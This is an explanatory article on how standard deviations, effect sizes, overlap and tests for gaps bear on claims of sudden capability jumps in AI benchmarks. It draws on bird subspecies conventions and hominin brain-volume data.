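# Means, standard deviations and full distributions in claims of sudden capability jumps

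## What is compared when a jump is claimed

People who forecast the course of AI often argue about discontinuities: cases where one system is so far ahead of the one before it that ordinary progress does not seem to account for the difference. The same word turns up in comparisons of species. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out an argument that joins the two. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, yet the evolutionary distance is small, so AI research may also hit a point where a small step brings an enormous gain. (AI Impacts does not find the argument convincing.)

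Claims of sudden capability jumps rest on measurements, such as test scores for AI systems and brain volumes or task results for animals. A *jump* is a large difference between a system and its predecessor. Whether a jump is also a discontinuity is a further judgement that depends on what is compared.

Suppose that an older system averages 50 points on a test and its successor averages 60, and that each system's results follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve around the average, with the same width. The usual measure of width is the *standard deviation* (SD), roughly the typical distance of a single result from the average. The table compares the 10-point improvement when the SD is 2 points and when it is 20.

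| | SD of 2 points | SD of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 95% of the older system's results | 46 to 54 | 10 to 90 |
| Middle 95% of the newer system's results | 56 to 64 | 20 to 100 |
| Share of the older system's results above 55 | 0.6% | 40% |
| Chance that a random result of the newer system beats a random result of the older one | over 99.9% | 64% |

With an SD of 2, the two systems' results hardly overlap, but with an SD of 20, the newer system loses more than a third of the individual match-ups despite its higher average. Someone who knows only the two averages cannot tell these cases apart. Dividing the 10-point difference by the SD shows how large it is relative to the spread of results. This *standardised difference*, d, is 5 in the left-hand column and 0.5 in the right-hand one.

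### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, and a rule for marking the answers. A system's *score* is usually the *mean*, or average, of its marks over all the items, so a system that gets 60 of 100 items right scores 60%. The *frontier* is the best score any system has achieved by a given date. A *distribution* is the set of values a quantity takes and how often each occurs.

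*Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial for medical researchers, calculates the standard deviation of the six values 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, whose mean is 3.3. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 1.2 if the sum of the squared distances is divided by five instead of six, which is the usual correction for a small sample.

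The *standard error* (SE) looks similar to the SD, but it measures how far an estimated mean is likely to be from the true one. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose fasting blood sugar has a mean of 106 mg/dL and an SD of 30. About 95% of such people should have levels between 46 and 166. The SE is the SD divided by the square root of the number of cases, 30/√36 = 5, so the true mean probably lies in a much narrower range, between 96 and 116. Habibzadeh checked the formula by simulating the study 10,000 times, and the simulated means had an SD of 5.01.

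Confusing the SD with the SE can create the appearance of a discontinuity where there is none. If a laboratory collects 400 results from each of the invented systems with an SD of 20, the SE of each mean is 1 point and the SE of the difference is about 1.4 points. The 10-point lead is about seven times that, so there is no reasonable doubt that the newer system has the higher mean. But 40% of the older system's results still lie above 55, because more data shrink the SE without reducing the overlap. On a chart, error bars of one SE would leave a wide gap between the two systems, while error bars of one SD would overlap.

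The medical tutorial ranks confusing the SD with the SE among the most frequent data entry errors in systematic reviews, and Habibzadeh accuses many authors of choosing the SE because it makes their data look less variable. The author checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a paper on the quality of AI benchmarks, requires researchers to state whether an error bar shows the SD or the SE.

### Three claims that share a name

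"Discontinuity" can mean a gap between two populations, a break in a trend, or an abrupt response to a small change in an input. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

A *gap* is a region between two distributions that holds few or no cases from either. Biologists look for gaps when they decide whether two groups of organisms are separate species. *Algorithmic approaches to aid species' delimitation in multidimensional morphospace* describes the working assumption that individuals of a species should form a cluster, with sparse or empty space between clusters. In *A new species of Escallonia (Escalloniaceae) from the inter-Andean tropical dry forests*, botanists measured the leaves and counted the flowers of their specimens. For each species, they estimated the region of measurements that holds at least 85% of its members, and they accepted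 a discontinuity only where the regions of two species did not overlap.

A significant difference between means is not enough to establish a jump. *Species Delimitation of Asteropyrum (Ranunculaceae) Based on Morphological, Molecular, and Ecological Variation* compared leaf shapes within a group of flowering plants. The differences between species were far too large to be due to chance, but they made up only 10.1% of the variation, while differences between individual plants made up 63.4%. The botanists concluded that the leaf shapes did not fit the prediction that there would be gaps between species.

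DNA barcoding, the identification of species from a short standard stretch of DNA, is an even plainer case. The method works well if the genetic distances between species are all larger than the distances within them. Meier, Zhang and Ali (2008), in *The use of mean instead of smallest interspecific distances*, objected that researchers were exaggerating this "barcoding gap" by using average distances between species, even though the closest pairs are the ones that would fill it. *Pitfalls of Establishing DNA Barcoding Systems in Protists* describes a study of anthozoans (corals and their relatives) that plotted the largest distances within species against the smallest distances between them and found not even a faint gap. Evidence for a gap therefore has to come from individual cases, above all those where the two distributions are closest to each other.

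A *trend break* is a departure, in level or slope, from the line that fits a series' earlier points. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses "discontinuity" in this sense, for abrupt progress far above extrapolation, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was well formed enough for the new point to stand clearly outside it. Showing a trend break therefore requires a dated series with a decent number of points before the supposed break. It also requires a sensible vertical axis. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that slopes and inflection points mean little unless the scores have natural units, which most benchmark scores lack.

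Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead reports a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024. The figures differ partly because the first comparison is between two kinds of model and the second is between two periods.

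Either way, the claim concerns the slope and doesn't require any single model to score far above its predecessor. Epoch AI lists eleven successive advances of the frontier between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. None is larger than 3.2 points, and the 90% confidence intervals of consecutive models overlap wherever Epoch gives both.

The invented systems also show that a gap between score distributions and a break in the trend are independent. With an SD of 2, there is a gap between the systems' scores, but if every earlier system had also gained 10 points on the one before, the trend would be a straight line and the latest gain would continue it. With an SD of 20, there is no gap, but if earlier systems had each gained 1 point, the 10-point step would be a clear break in the trend.

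An *abrupt response* is a large change in what a model can do caused by a small change in an input, such as the model's number of parameters. Establishing one requires an experiment that varies the input in small steps, holds everything else constant and repeats the training at each step. A history of releases can't establish it, because developers usually change size, data and methods together.

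Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on tasks such as addition, using hundreds of seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) at each size. At many sizes the results were *bimodal*, with one cluster of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers than those in training and another that had not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the mean over all runs moved more smoothly because the share of successful runs rose gradually. Researchers usually plot one run per size, and a single run is likely to fall in the larger cluster, so their graph may show a jump at a size where only the odds of success have shifted. The successful cluster did appear suddenly, but at a smaller size, once the models had enough layers or enough width.

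### A distribution of what?

The invented example does not define what counts as a single "result". The term could mean at least five things, and the same jump can look large or small depending on which is meant.

For species, the cases are individuals. People tend to have this population in mind when they compare an AI system with "humans", but benchmark makers rarely publish individual scores. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* criticizes them for reporting an average human score without the individual scores they must have averaged. Without those scores, nobody can work out what share of people a system outperforms. A single AI model has no direct counterpart to this population because its copies are identical.

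The cases compared can be the items within a benchmark. If each item is marked right or wrong, the SD across items depends only on the proportion of correct answers, p, and equals √(p(1−p)). That is 50 percentage points at a score of 50% and 49 at a score of 60%, so a rise from 50% to 60% is a standardised difference of only 0.2. The rise could hardly appear as a gap between the two distributions, because both consist only of zeros and ones.

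The spread across items can help estimate how far a score would move with a different set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. The choice of questions alone gives the number of correct answers an SD of 5, so the lead of 2 is not reliable evidence that the second model is better, even if both models would give the same answers every time.

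Language models pick their words partly at random, so one model's scores on repeated attempts at the same items form a distribution. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports three runs of one model under settings that remove most of the randomness. The SD across runs was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. A 10-point improvement is therefore more than 20 of these SDs, but only a fifth of the SD across items scored right or wrong. Both figures are correct because they describe variation in different populations, runs and items. *VANTAGE-Bench* warns against using the small SD across runs to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same items.

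Training runs are another population, in which each case is a separate model made from the same recipe with a different seed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the SD of the final scores across such runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe for adapting an existing model and found that scores varied between runs roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 percentage points implied by a sample of 1,000 items. The size of this spread is mostly unknown for large models because, as Zhao and colleagues note, training many of them is prohibitively expensive. A comparison of two flagship models therefore uses only one training run of each. *VANTAGE-Bench* uses "seed variance" in a different sense, for variation across repeated answers from a finished model, which involves no retraining.

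Finally, the cases can be the different models released in a period. Epoch AI lists twelve for July 2026, with ECI scores from 145 (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) to 162 (Claude Opus 5), a mean of about 155 and an SD of about 5. This range is wider than a year of frontier progress. The frontier is the maximum of a population like this one, so it can jump when a single developer releases a much better model, even if the typical new model is no better than before. It can also stay flat in a month with many releases, as it did in July, when none of the twelve models beat Claude Fable 5, released in June.

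### Why forecasters care

A sudden advance gives less warning than a gradual one of the same size, because gradual progress lets people see weaker versions of a capability first and prepare for stronger ones. AI Impacts connects discontinuities with one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, a single deployment that matters more than all the others, and very sudden and surprising events generally. The first two arguably require a large discontinuity, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

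Continuity is not quite the same as warning. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes a jump off the earlier curve from a steep slope and from a change that happens in a short time. A steep but unbroken trend may leave people as little time to react as a jump would. A jump could even help by alerting people, though perhaps too late for them to do much. People may instead get used to slow, steady progress and fail to notice how far it has gone.

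## Difference of means, standard deviations and overlap

The simplest measure of a jump is the raw difference between two means. It works well when the units mean something on their own, as millimetres and hours do, but many scales have no such units. OnlineStatBook's *Difference Between Two Means* describes a survey in which people rated on a 7-point scale how wrong animal research is. The women's average was 1.47 units above the men's, and it isn't clear whether that is a lot, because it isn't clear what one unit amounts to. Researchers commonly use the standardised difference instead:

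d = (mean of the later group − mean of the earlier group) / SD

When two groups of the same size have slightly different SDs, the usual divisor for the difference of means is the square root of the average of the two squared SDs.

Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these labels are arbitrary. Even a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it represented a reliable reduction in suicides. The labels also don't describe how much the individual cases in the two groups overlap.

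### From d to overlap

Three formulas convert d into shares of individual cases. They assume that both groups are normally distributed with the same SD, and all three use the function Φ (the Greek letter phi). Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Half the cases lie below the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Higher up, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.977. Below the mean, z is negative. Because the curve is symmetrical, Φ(−1) = 1 − Φ(1) = 0.16.

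The overlap of two distributions is the area under both curves. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* traces the idea to the statisticians Gini, Livada and Weitzman, and notes that psychologists arrived at it independently. Inman and Bradley studied the case of two normal curves with equal SDs in 1989, according to *A Simpson Based Estimation Approach for the Overlapping Coefficient* (2026). These curves cross halfway between the means, d/2 SDs from each. The shared area consists of the earlier group's upper tail above the crossing point and the later group's lower tail below it. Each tail has an area of Φ(−d/2), so the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2).

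The share of the later group above the earlier group's mean is Φ(d), because the earlier mean lies d standard deviations below the later one. Φ(d) is also the share of the earlier group that an average member of the later group outperforms. Coe (2002) illustrates this with two groups of 19 people and a d of 0.8. The middle person in the better group, ranked 10th, would rank about 4th in the other group, ahead of 79% of its members.

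The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of the later group scores higher than a random member of the earlier one. If we repeatedly draw one case from each group and subtract the earlier from the later, the differences average d standard deviations. Because both draws vary, the SD of these differences is √2 (about 1.41) times that of single cases. The share of differences above zero is therefore Φ(d/√2). Psychometrica, a website with statistical calculators, uses this formula under the name "common language effect size".

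| d | Overlap, 2Φ(−d/2) | Later group above the earlier mean, Φ(d) | Later case beats earlier case, Φ(d/√2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 97.7% | 92% |
| 3 | 13% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 4 | 5% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

*Investigative Interviewing Research* uses the figures for d = 0.5 to criticise research on lie detection. A cue on which the means of liars and truth tellers differ by half an SD counts as a medium effect, yet the two groups overlap by 80%, and the cue does very little to tell them apart.

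Assigning every case above the midpoint between the means to the later group, and the rest to the earlier group, misplaces 31% of each group at d = 1. This error rate is half the 62% overlap because the overlap is the sum of the two groups' error rates. An overlap of 62% therefore does not mean that 62% of cases are impossible to place.

### What "one standard deviation" conceals

When a new system's mean score is one standard deviation above an older system's, their scores still overlap considerably. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 16% of the older system's scores lie above the newer system's mean, and the older system scores higher in 24% of random pairings.

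Charts can mislead in the same way. If each mean has an error bar of one SD in both directions, the bars meet at d = 2, where each reaches halfway to the other mean. Just above d = 2, the chart shows a gap between the bars, but the distributions still share about 32% of their area, because each bar covers only the middle 68% of its group. Bars of two SDs don't separate until d = 4, where the overlap is 5%.

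Error bars of one SE can be far apart even when the distributions are almost identical. With n cases per group, each bar extends SD/√n from the mean, so the bars separate once d exceeds 2/√n. With 100 cases per group, this threshold is a d of 0.2, where the distributions overlap by 92%. With 10,000, it is 0.02, and the overlap is 99%.

### How taxonomists set a cut-off

Bird taxonomists argued for decades about how distinct a regional population must be to count as a subspecies. In practice, many of them accepted a difference in averages. Rand and Traylor (1950), in *The Amount of Overlap Allowable for Subspecies*, thought this was the most common criterion. They quoted the ornithologist B. W. Tucker, who argued that a sufficiently delicate analysis can show a difference between any two populations. Under this criterion, every fairly isolated wood, moor or marsh would therefore end up with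 its own subspecies of each bird that seldom moves around.

Ginsburg proposed a numerical solution in 1938 in *Arithmetical Definition of the Species, Subspecies and Race Concept*. The 75% rule caught on instead, under which a subspecies is valid if three quarters of its members are identifiable. By 1948, *Subspecific Identification of Single Specimens* described this as a currently accepted convention. In 1949, Amadon pointed out in *The Seventy-Five Per Cent Rule for Subspecies* that taxonomists were using the rule in two very different ways. Some required 75% of one population to be separable from 75% of the other, while others required 75% of one population to be separable from practically all of the other.

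Amadon took an example from Rand's work on spruce grouse. Rand had sorted 70 birds of one form and 15 of another into colour classes from brown to grey. The brownest 75% of the first form were all browner than the greyest 75% of the second, so Rand accepted the two forms as separate subspecies. But only 22 of the 70 birds and 1 of the 15 were outside the other form's range of colour, so a taxonomist could identify only 31% of the first form and 7% of the second with certainty.

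Amadon preferred the stricter reading, "75 per cent from 99+ per cent". The rule can't demand separation from literally 100%, because a normal curve never quite reaches zero (although, as he noted, nobody will ever measure a sparrow the size of an eagle). He set the limits of a population at 3.24 SDs on either side of the mean, which takes in 99.9% of it. For 75% of the smaller population to lie below the lower limit of the larger one, the difference between the means must be at least

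3.24 × (SD of the larger) + 0.68 × (SD of the smaller)

because 75% of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.68 SDs above its mean. He worked this through on the wings of North American turkey vultures. Eastern birds averaged 547 mm with an SD of 7.55, and western birds averaged 504 mm with an SD of 10.53. The required difference is 32 mm and the actual one is 43, so the eastern and western birds pass easily. Southern birds averaged 490 mm, 14 mm less than the western ones, and only about 12% of western birds were above the southern upper limit. Amadon concluded that the western birds did not deserve a name separate from the southern ones. Yet the d between them is about 1.5, nearly double what psychologists call large.

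The best-known alternative is the coefficient of difference (CD) of the zoologist Ernst Mayr, which divides the difference between the means by the sum of the two SDs:

CD = (M₂ − M₁) / (SD₁ + SD₂)

The usual cut-off for the CD is 1.28. At that value, the point 1.28 SDs above the lower group's mean is also 1.28 SDs below the higher group's mean, measuring each distance in that group's own SDs. Since Φ(1.28) = 0.90, about 90% of each group lies on its own side of that point, even if the SDs are unequal. If the SDs are equal, a CD of 1.28 corresponds to a d of 2.56, and 75% of one group lies beyond 97% of the other. The cut-off is thus a looser version of Amadon's rule. The CD is 2.4 for the eastern and western vultures and 0.75 for the western and southern ones.

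The next table converts the main conventions into d and overlap, again for normal distributions with equal SDs.

| Convention | Smallest d that meets it | Overlap at that d |
|---|---|---|
| 75% separable from 75% | 1.35 | 50% |
| 84% from 84% (means differ by the sum of the SDs) | 2.0 | 32% |
| 90% from 90% (CD of 1.28) | 2.56 | 20% |
| 97% from 97% | 3.76 | 6% |
| 75% from 99+% | 3.92 | 5% |

Amadon treated the last two as roughly equivalent. A chart with one-SD bars encourages readers to apply the convention in the second row by eye. Amadon thought that convention was too weak even for distinguishing a subspecies.

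Rand and Traylor thought his rule was too strict, since many accepted subspecies did not meet it, and suggested requiring 80 to 90% of each group to be separable from 80 to 90% of the other. They also had a logical objection to any rule of the form "75% from all". Their example was a salamander that always has a red back west of the Mississippi. If 75% of the eastern animals had black backs and the rest red ones, those 75% would be separable from all the western animals, but no western animal would be separable from all the eastern ones. The result would therefore depend on which group was tested against the other, unless the rule had to hold in both directions.

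No calculation can settle which cut-off is right. Amadon himself said that any limit must be arbitrary, and *The Taxonomic Basis of Subspecies Listed as Threatened and Endangered* also criticizes the 75% rule as arbitrary. Pyle (2025), in *Practical Taxonomy for North American Birds*, notes that bird taxonomists have still used the rule as a guideline. Patten (2010), in *Null Expectations in Subspecies Diagnosis*, estimates that perhaps half of all named bird subspecies would not stand up to scrutiny, because widely accepted standards are lacking.

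*The Use of Coefficient of Difference (CD) in Systematic Zoology* (Bilgin, 1999) advises against the coefficient of difference because it is statistically weak and handles only one trait at a time, while different traits often vary in different directions. Bilgin recommended the t-test or analysis of variance for a few traits and multivariate distances for many. The advice about many traits is sound, but the t-test only establishes whether two means differ, and Tucker argued that they practically always do. Patten's view that a subspecies should be based on effect size rather than on a difference between means is much closer to what a claim about a gap requires.

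### Where a mean or a d misleads

All the conversions from d to overlap fail if the groups have different widths. Suppose two groups both have a mean of 0, but one has an SD of 1 and the other an SD of 2. Then d is zero and the probability of superiority is exactly 50%. But a value of 3 is three SDs above the mean for the narrow group and only 1.5 for the wide one. Values above 3 make up 0.13% of the narrow group and 6.7% of the wide one, so they are about 50 times as common in the wide group. Someone who cares only about the best results would therefore find the groups very different, even though their averages are the same. The two curves share about 68% of their area, not the 100% that a conversion from d would give.

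Skewed data cause a similar problem. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes in psychology, points out that the same d can come from groups whose distributions have very different shapes. In their standard forms, both d and the common language effect size can correctly describe a shift in the middle of a distribution but miss differences in the tails.

Even when the SDs are equal, a shift in the mean has a much larger effect on the tails than on the middle. At d = 1, results more than three SDs above the earlier mean become 17 times as common, rising from 0.13% to 2.3%. A capability that appears only in exceptional results can therefore seem to emerge suddenly, although the distribution has moved by only one SD.

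Looking at one trait at a time can also hide a separation. Two groups that differ by d = 1 on each of nine independent traits overlap by 62% on any single trait. If we measure each trait in SDs and add up each individual's nine values, the means of the totals differ by 9. Because the traits are independent, their squared SDs add up, so the total has an SD of √9 = 3. The total therefore has a d of 9/3 = 3, and the overlap is only 13%. In general, the distance between two groups over several independent traits is the square root of the sum of the squared d's.

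This result depends heavily on the traits being independent. If every pair of the nine traits has a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the SD of the total rises to 6.7 and its d falls to 1.3. If the correlation is perfect, the nine traits are effectively one trait and d stays at 1. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard multivariate measure, corrects for these correlations. Amadon warned against ignoring them and adding up the percentages for separate traits. If wing length identifies 30% of the birds and tail length identifies 30%, the two together don't necessarily identify 60%, because with perfectly correlated traits they would identify the same birds. He recommended going through the specimens and counting each identifiable bird once.

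### Testing for a difference

Researchers use statistical tests to judge whether a difference could plausibly have arisen by chance. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference.

The t-test divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference to get t. For two groups of n cases each, t = d × √(n/2), so the p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. For the invented systems with an SD of 20, which had 400 results each and a d of 0.5, t is 7.1. With 10,000 cases per group, a d of 0.1 gives the same t. Both p-values are below one in a hundred billion, but the overlap is 80% in the first case and 96% in the second. A tiny p-value shows that the means differ, but it doesn't show whether even one case lies outside the other group's range. *Viral Quasispecies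 Inference from Single Observations* notes that an effect size such as d doesn't depend on the sample size in this way.

The Mann–Whitney test uses ranks, so it does not need normal distributions. It compares every earlier case with every later one and counts how often the later case is higher. Suppose an older system scores 3, 5 and 6 and a newer one scores 4, 7 and 8. The 4 is higher than one of the older scores, and the 7 and the 8 are higher than all three, so the newer system wins seven of the nine pairs. That share, 78%, is an estimate of the probability of superiority. The p-value is based on all 20 ways of dividing six ranks into two groups of three. Four of these give the newer system at least seven wins and another four give the older system at least seven, so p = 8/20 = 0.4, which means chance could easily explain the newer system's lead.

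Neither test is suited to the groups with equal means and SDs of 1 and 2, since they don't differ in mean or in the share of wins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more general. It compares the share of each group at or below every value on the scale and uses the largest difference between the two shares. For these groups, the largest difference is 0.16, at about 1.4 above the mean, where 91% of the narrow group and 75% of the wide one lie below. A difference of that size is significant at the usual 5% level once each group has about 140 cases. For normal groups with equal SDs, the largest difference equals one minus the overlap, or 0.38 at d = 1. The test shares the t-test's limitation that any difference above zero becomes significant with enough data.

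### Testing for more than one cluster

None of these tests can detect a gap. To look for one, researchers can pool the cases from all groups and check whether the combined distribution has one peak or several.

In *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced a test of whether a sample comes from a distribution with a single peak. The test uses the cumulative curve of the pooled sample, which shows the share of cases at or below each value. If a distribution has a single peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters produce a curve that steepens, flattens in the sparse region between them and then steepens again. The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to the sample's, and the largest vertical distance between the two curves is the dip. It then compares the dip with those of random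 samples from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely. They chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from one with several peaks.

R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* explains that the test's null hypothesis is a single peak, so a low p-value is evidence of at least two. A high p-value doesn't prove there is only one, because the sample may be too small to reveal a second. Researchers can apply the same test to any set of single values, including the final scores of many training runs.

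The dip test is much harder to pass than the tests for a difference. If two equally large normal groups have the same SD, their combined distribution has only one peak until d exceeds 2. So there is no valley between the groups at the point where bars of one SD stop touching. At d = 2.56, which corresponds to the taxonomists' cut-off of 1.28, the density midway between the means is still 84% of the density at the peaks. It falls to 64% at d = 3, 27% at d = 4 and 9% at d = 5. Populations that easily count as different under most of the taxonomists' conventions can therefore have many cases in between. A region with almost no cases, which is what "gap" ordinarily suggests, requires a d of about 5 or 6.

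Mixture models can pick up clusters that are too close together to form separate peaks. The researcher first fits one normal curve to the pooled data, and then a sum of two, each with its own mean, SD and share of the cases. The standard fitting procedure starts from a guess, then alternates between calculating the probability that each case belongs to each curve and re-estimating the curves from those probabilities, until the results settle. Two curves always fit at least as well as one, since they have five adjustable numbers instead of two, so the comparison has to include a penalty for the extra ones. The method's weakness is that it assumes each cluster is normally distributed. Two normal curves often fit a single skewed population better than one does, with the second curve covering only the population's long tail.

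Two clusters also may not correspond to the two groups being compared. For example, males and females of one species can form separate peaks in body size. A researcher who finds two clusters has to check the labels to see whether the earlier cases make up one cluster and the later cases the other.

### How small samples create false gaps

The range of a sample grows with the number of cases, because extreme values are rare and a small sample usually misses them. Amadon cited a calculation that 12 specimens have, on average, only half the range of 1,000 from the same population. Rand and Traylor's figures put the range of five birds at about half that of 75. Two small samples can therefore have a gap between their ranges that more data would fill.

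This happened with the wings of female belted kingfishers. In a sample of 18 eastern and 10 western birds, every eastern wing was shorter than 165 mm and every western wing was at least that long. Rand and Traylor then added the birds in the Chicago Natural History Museum, which brought the totals to 44 eastern and 12 western birds. In this larger sample, fewer than 20% of the western birds had wing lengths outside the eastern range, and Rand and Traylor expected further western specimens to increase the overlap.

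False gaps of this kind are not unusual. Two normal populations with d = 2, one earlier and one later, overlap by 32%. If a researcher draws three cases from each, there is a 62% chance that every later case will be higher than every earlier one. The chance is 38% with five cases from each and 9% with ten. The problem is serious for fossil species, many of which have only a few measurable skulls. It applies equally to an AI comparison with three runs per system.

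The Mann–Whitney test gives some protection against reading too much into complete separation in small samples. With three cases in each group, 2 of the 20 possible arrangements separate the groups completely, so p = 0.1, which is not significant at the 5% level. With five in each group, p = 0.008. That would be good evidence that the populations differ, but not of a gap between them, since overlapping populations with d = 2 produce complete separation more than a third of the time.

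Researchers can also create a gap by leaving out awkward cases. Rand and Traylor describe an ornithologist who named a new subspecies of white-throated swift for its longer wings. He reported a wing range of 128 to 145 mm for the existing form and an average of 146.3 mm for the new one. A footnote mentioned a 147 mm bird of the existing form, which he had apparently left out as exceptional. Including it would have put the new form's average inside the existing form's range. Another author measured, as far as possible, typical specimens, meaning those that best showed the differences he was trying to establish. Rand and Traylor called this inexcusable, arguing that extreme specimens are part of the population even though they are rare.

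## Brain volume from early hominins to modern humans

Brain volume has natural units, and researchers have measured it in living animals and in hominin fossils up to seven million years old. *Hominins* are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Brains don't fossilise, so researchers usually measure endocranial volume (ECV), the volume of the space inside the braincase. How much a bigger brain adds to an animal's abilities is a separate question.

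### Chimpanzees and living people

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) converts the brain weights of 906 people into a mean endocranial volume of 1,244 ml with an SD of 124 ml, or 10% of the mean. For chimpanzees, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, 2023) gives a mean of 405 ml but no SD. A tenth of the mean, about 40 ml, is a reasonable guess, since the SD was 9.4% of the mean among the 542 rhesus macaques in *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness*. The guess also fits the chimpanzee range of 307 to 461 ml in *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*, which is just under four such SDs wide, about the spread expected from a few dozen skulls.

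With these figures, the means are 839 ml apart and d is about 9. The SDs are very unequal, so the taxonomists' coefficient of difference is a safer measure. It is 5.1, four times the usual cut-off. If both distributions were normal, fewer than one in a million of either species would fall on the wrong side of a dividing line at 610 ml. Normal curves are unreliable that far into the tail, but the measured skulls also show a wide gap. *Small-Bodied Humans from Palau, Micronesia* puts the lower end of a sample of 147 modern humans at about 1,000 ml, more than twice the largest chimpanzee value, 461 ml. A larger human sample would include lower values (Gingerich's figures imply that about 2% of people are below 1,000 ml), but none close to 461 ml.

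Researchers usually take logarithms of brain volumes, because adding 400 ml to a 400 ml brain matters more biologically than adding it to a large one. On a natural-log scale, an SD of 10% becomes about 0.10 whatever the mean, and d is ln(1,244/405)/0.10, or about 11. The result also depends on the source of the means. *Evolution of primate vocal repertoires* notes chimpanzee means of 394 and 356 ml in different compilations, a difference of nearly one chimpanzee SD. The choice of scale and source doesn't change the conclusion for living species, since a d of 5 or 6 is already enough to leave the region between two groups almost empty, but it can for fossils, where the differences are smaller.

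### The species in between

The gap exists today because the hominins that once filled it are extinct. The table lists some of the fossil groups in order of brain volume, with Tattersall's means, ranges and numbers of skulls. The last two columns compare each group with the one above it on the log scale, assuming an SD of 10% for every group.

| Group | Mean (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls | d | Overlap |
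|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living chimpanzees | 405 | 307–461 | | | |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 461 | 400–560 | 9 | 1.3 | 52% |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 509–687 | 6 | 2.8 | 16% |
| Dmanisi hominins (Georgia) | 640 | 546–775 | 5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 825 | 750–900 | 4 | 2.5 | 20% |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 | 1.5 | 45% |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 | 2.5 | 22% |
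| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 | 2.0 | 32% |

The groups with the smallest and largest brains differ by 13 SDs, but no two neighbouring groups differ by more than 2.8, and the observed ranges of neighbours always overlap. Only the step to *H. habilis* exceeds the taxonomists' cut-off of 2.56. The groups are ordered by brain size rather than descent (chimpanzees are our cousins, and the Asian *H. erectus* may well have left no descendants). Even so, there is no gap of several hundred millilitres anywhere in the brain volumes of all these skulls.

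Some of the overlaps depend on a single skull. Tattersall's table gives the smallest *H. habilis* braincase as 509 ml, but his text gives 582 ml. With the higher figure, the *H. habilis* range no longer overlaps with that of *A. africanus*. The Dmanisi skulls would still fill the gap, though palaeontologists disagree about whether they count as *Homo*.

Coarser groups don't produce a clear gap either. Weber's *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) sorts 193 fossils into three groups (mean ± SD): hominins before *Homo* (454 ± 64 ml), early and middle *Homo* (1,012 ± 255 ml), and Neanderthals with *H. sapiens* (1,443 ± 155 ml). The differences are statistically significant, but the coefficient of difference is 1.75 between the first two groups and only 1.05 between the last two, which is too low to justify even a subspecies. The middle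 group's SD is 25% of its mean because the group spans *H. habilis* to the people of the Middle Pleistocene, so the SD reflects well over a million years of change as well as variation among individuals who lived at the same time.

There was a real gap in brain volume between some hominins that lived at the same time. *Homo naledi*, a small-bodied species from South Africa with a mean ECV of 512 ml, lived about 300,000 years ago, when *H. heidelbergensis* was also alive. The two species' means differ by a d of almost 9. *Homo floresiensis*, at 426 ml, was still alive about 100,000 years ago. Studies of the trend towards modern humans normally exclude *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* as side branches. This is defensible, but it means that the smooth trend describes one broad lineage, not all hominins.

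The growth has also gone into reverse. Tattersall puts the mean for more than 500 recent people at 1,330 ml, 11% below the Pleistocene mean. (His range for them, 1,250 to 1,730 ml, can't be the full modern spread, because its lower end is above the mean of Gingerich's 906 people.)

### Allowing for body size

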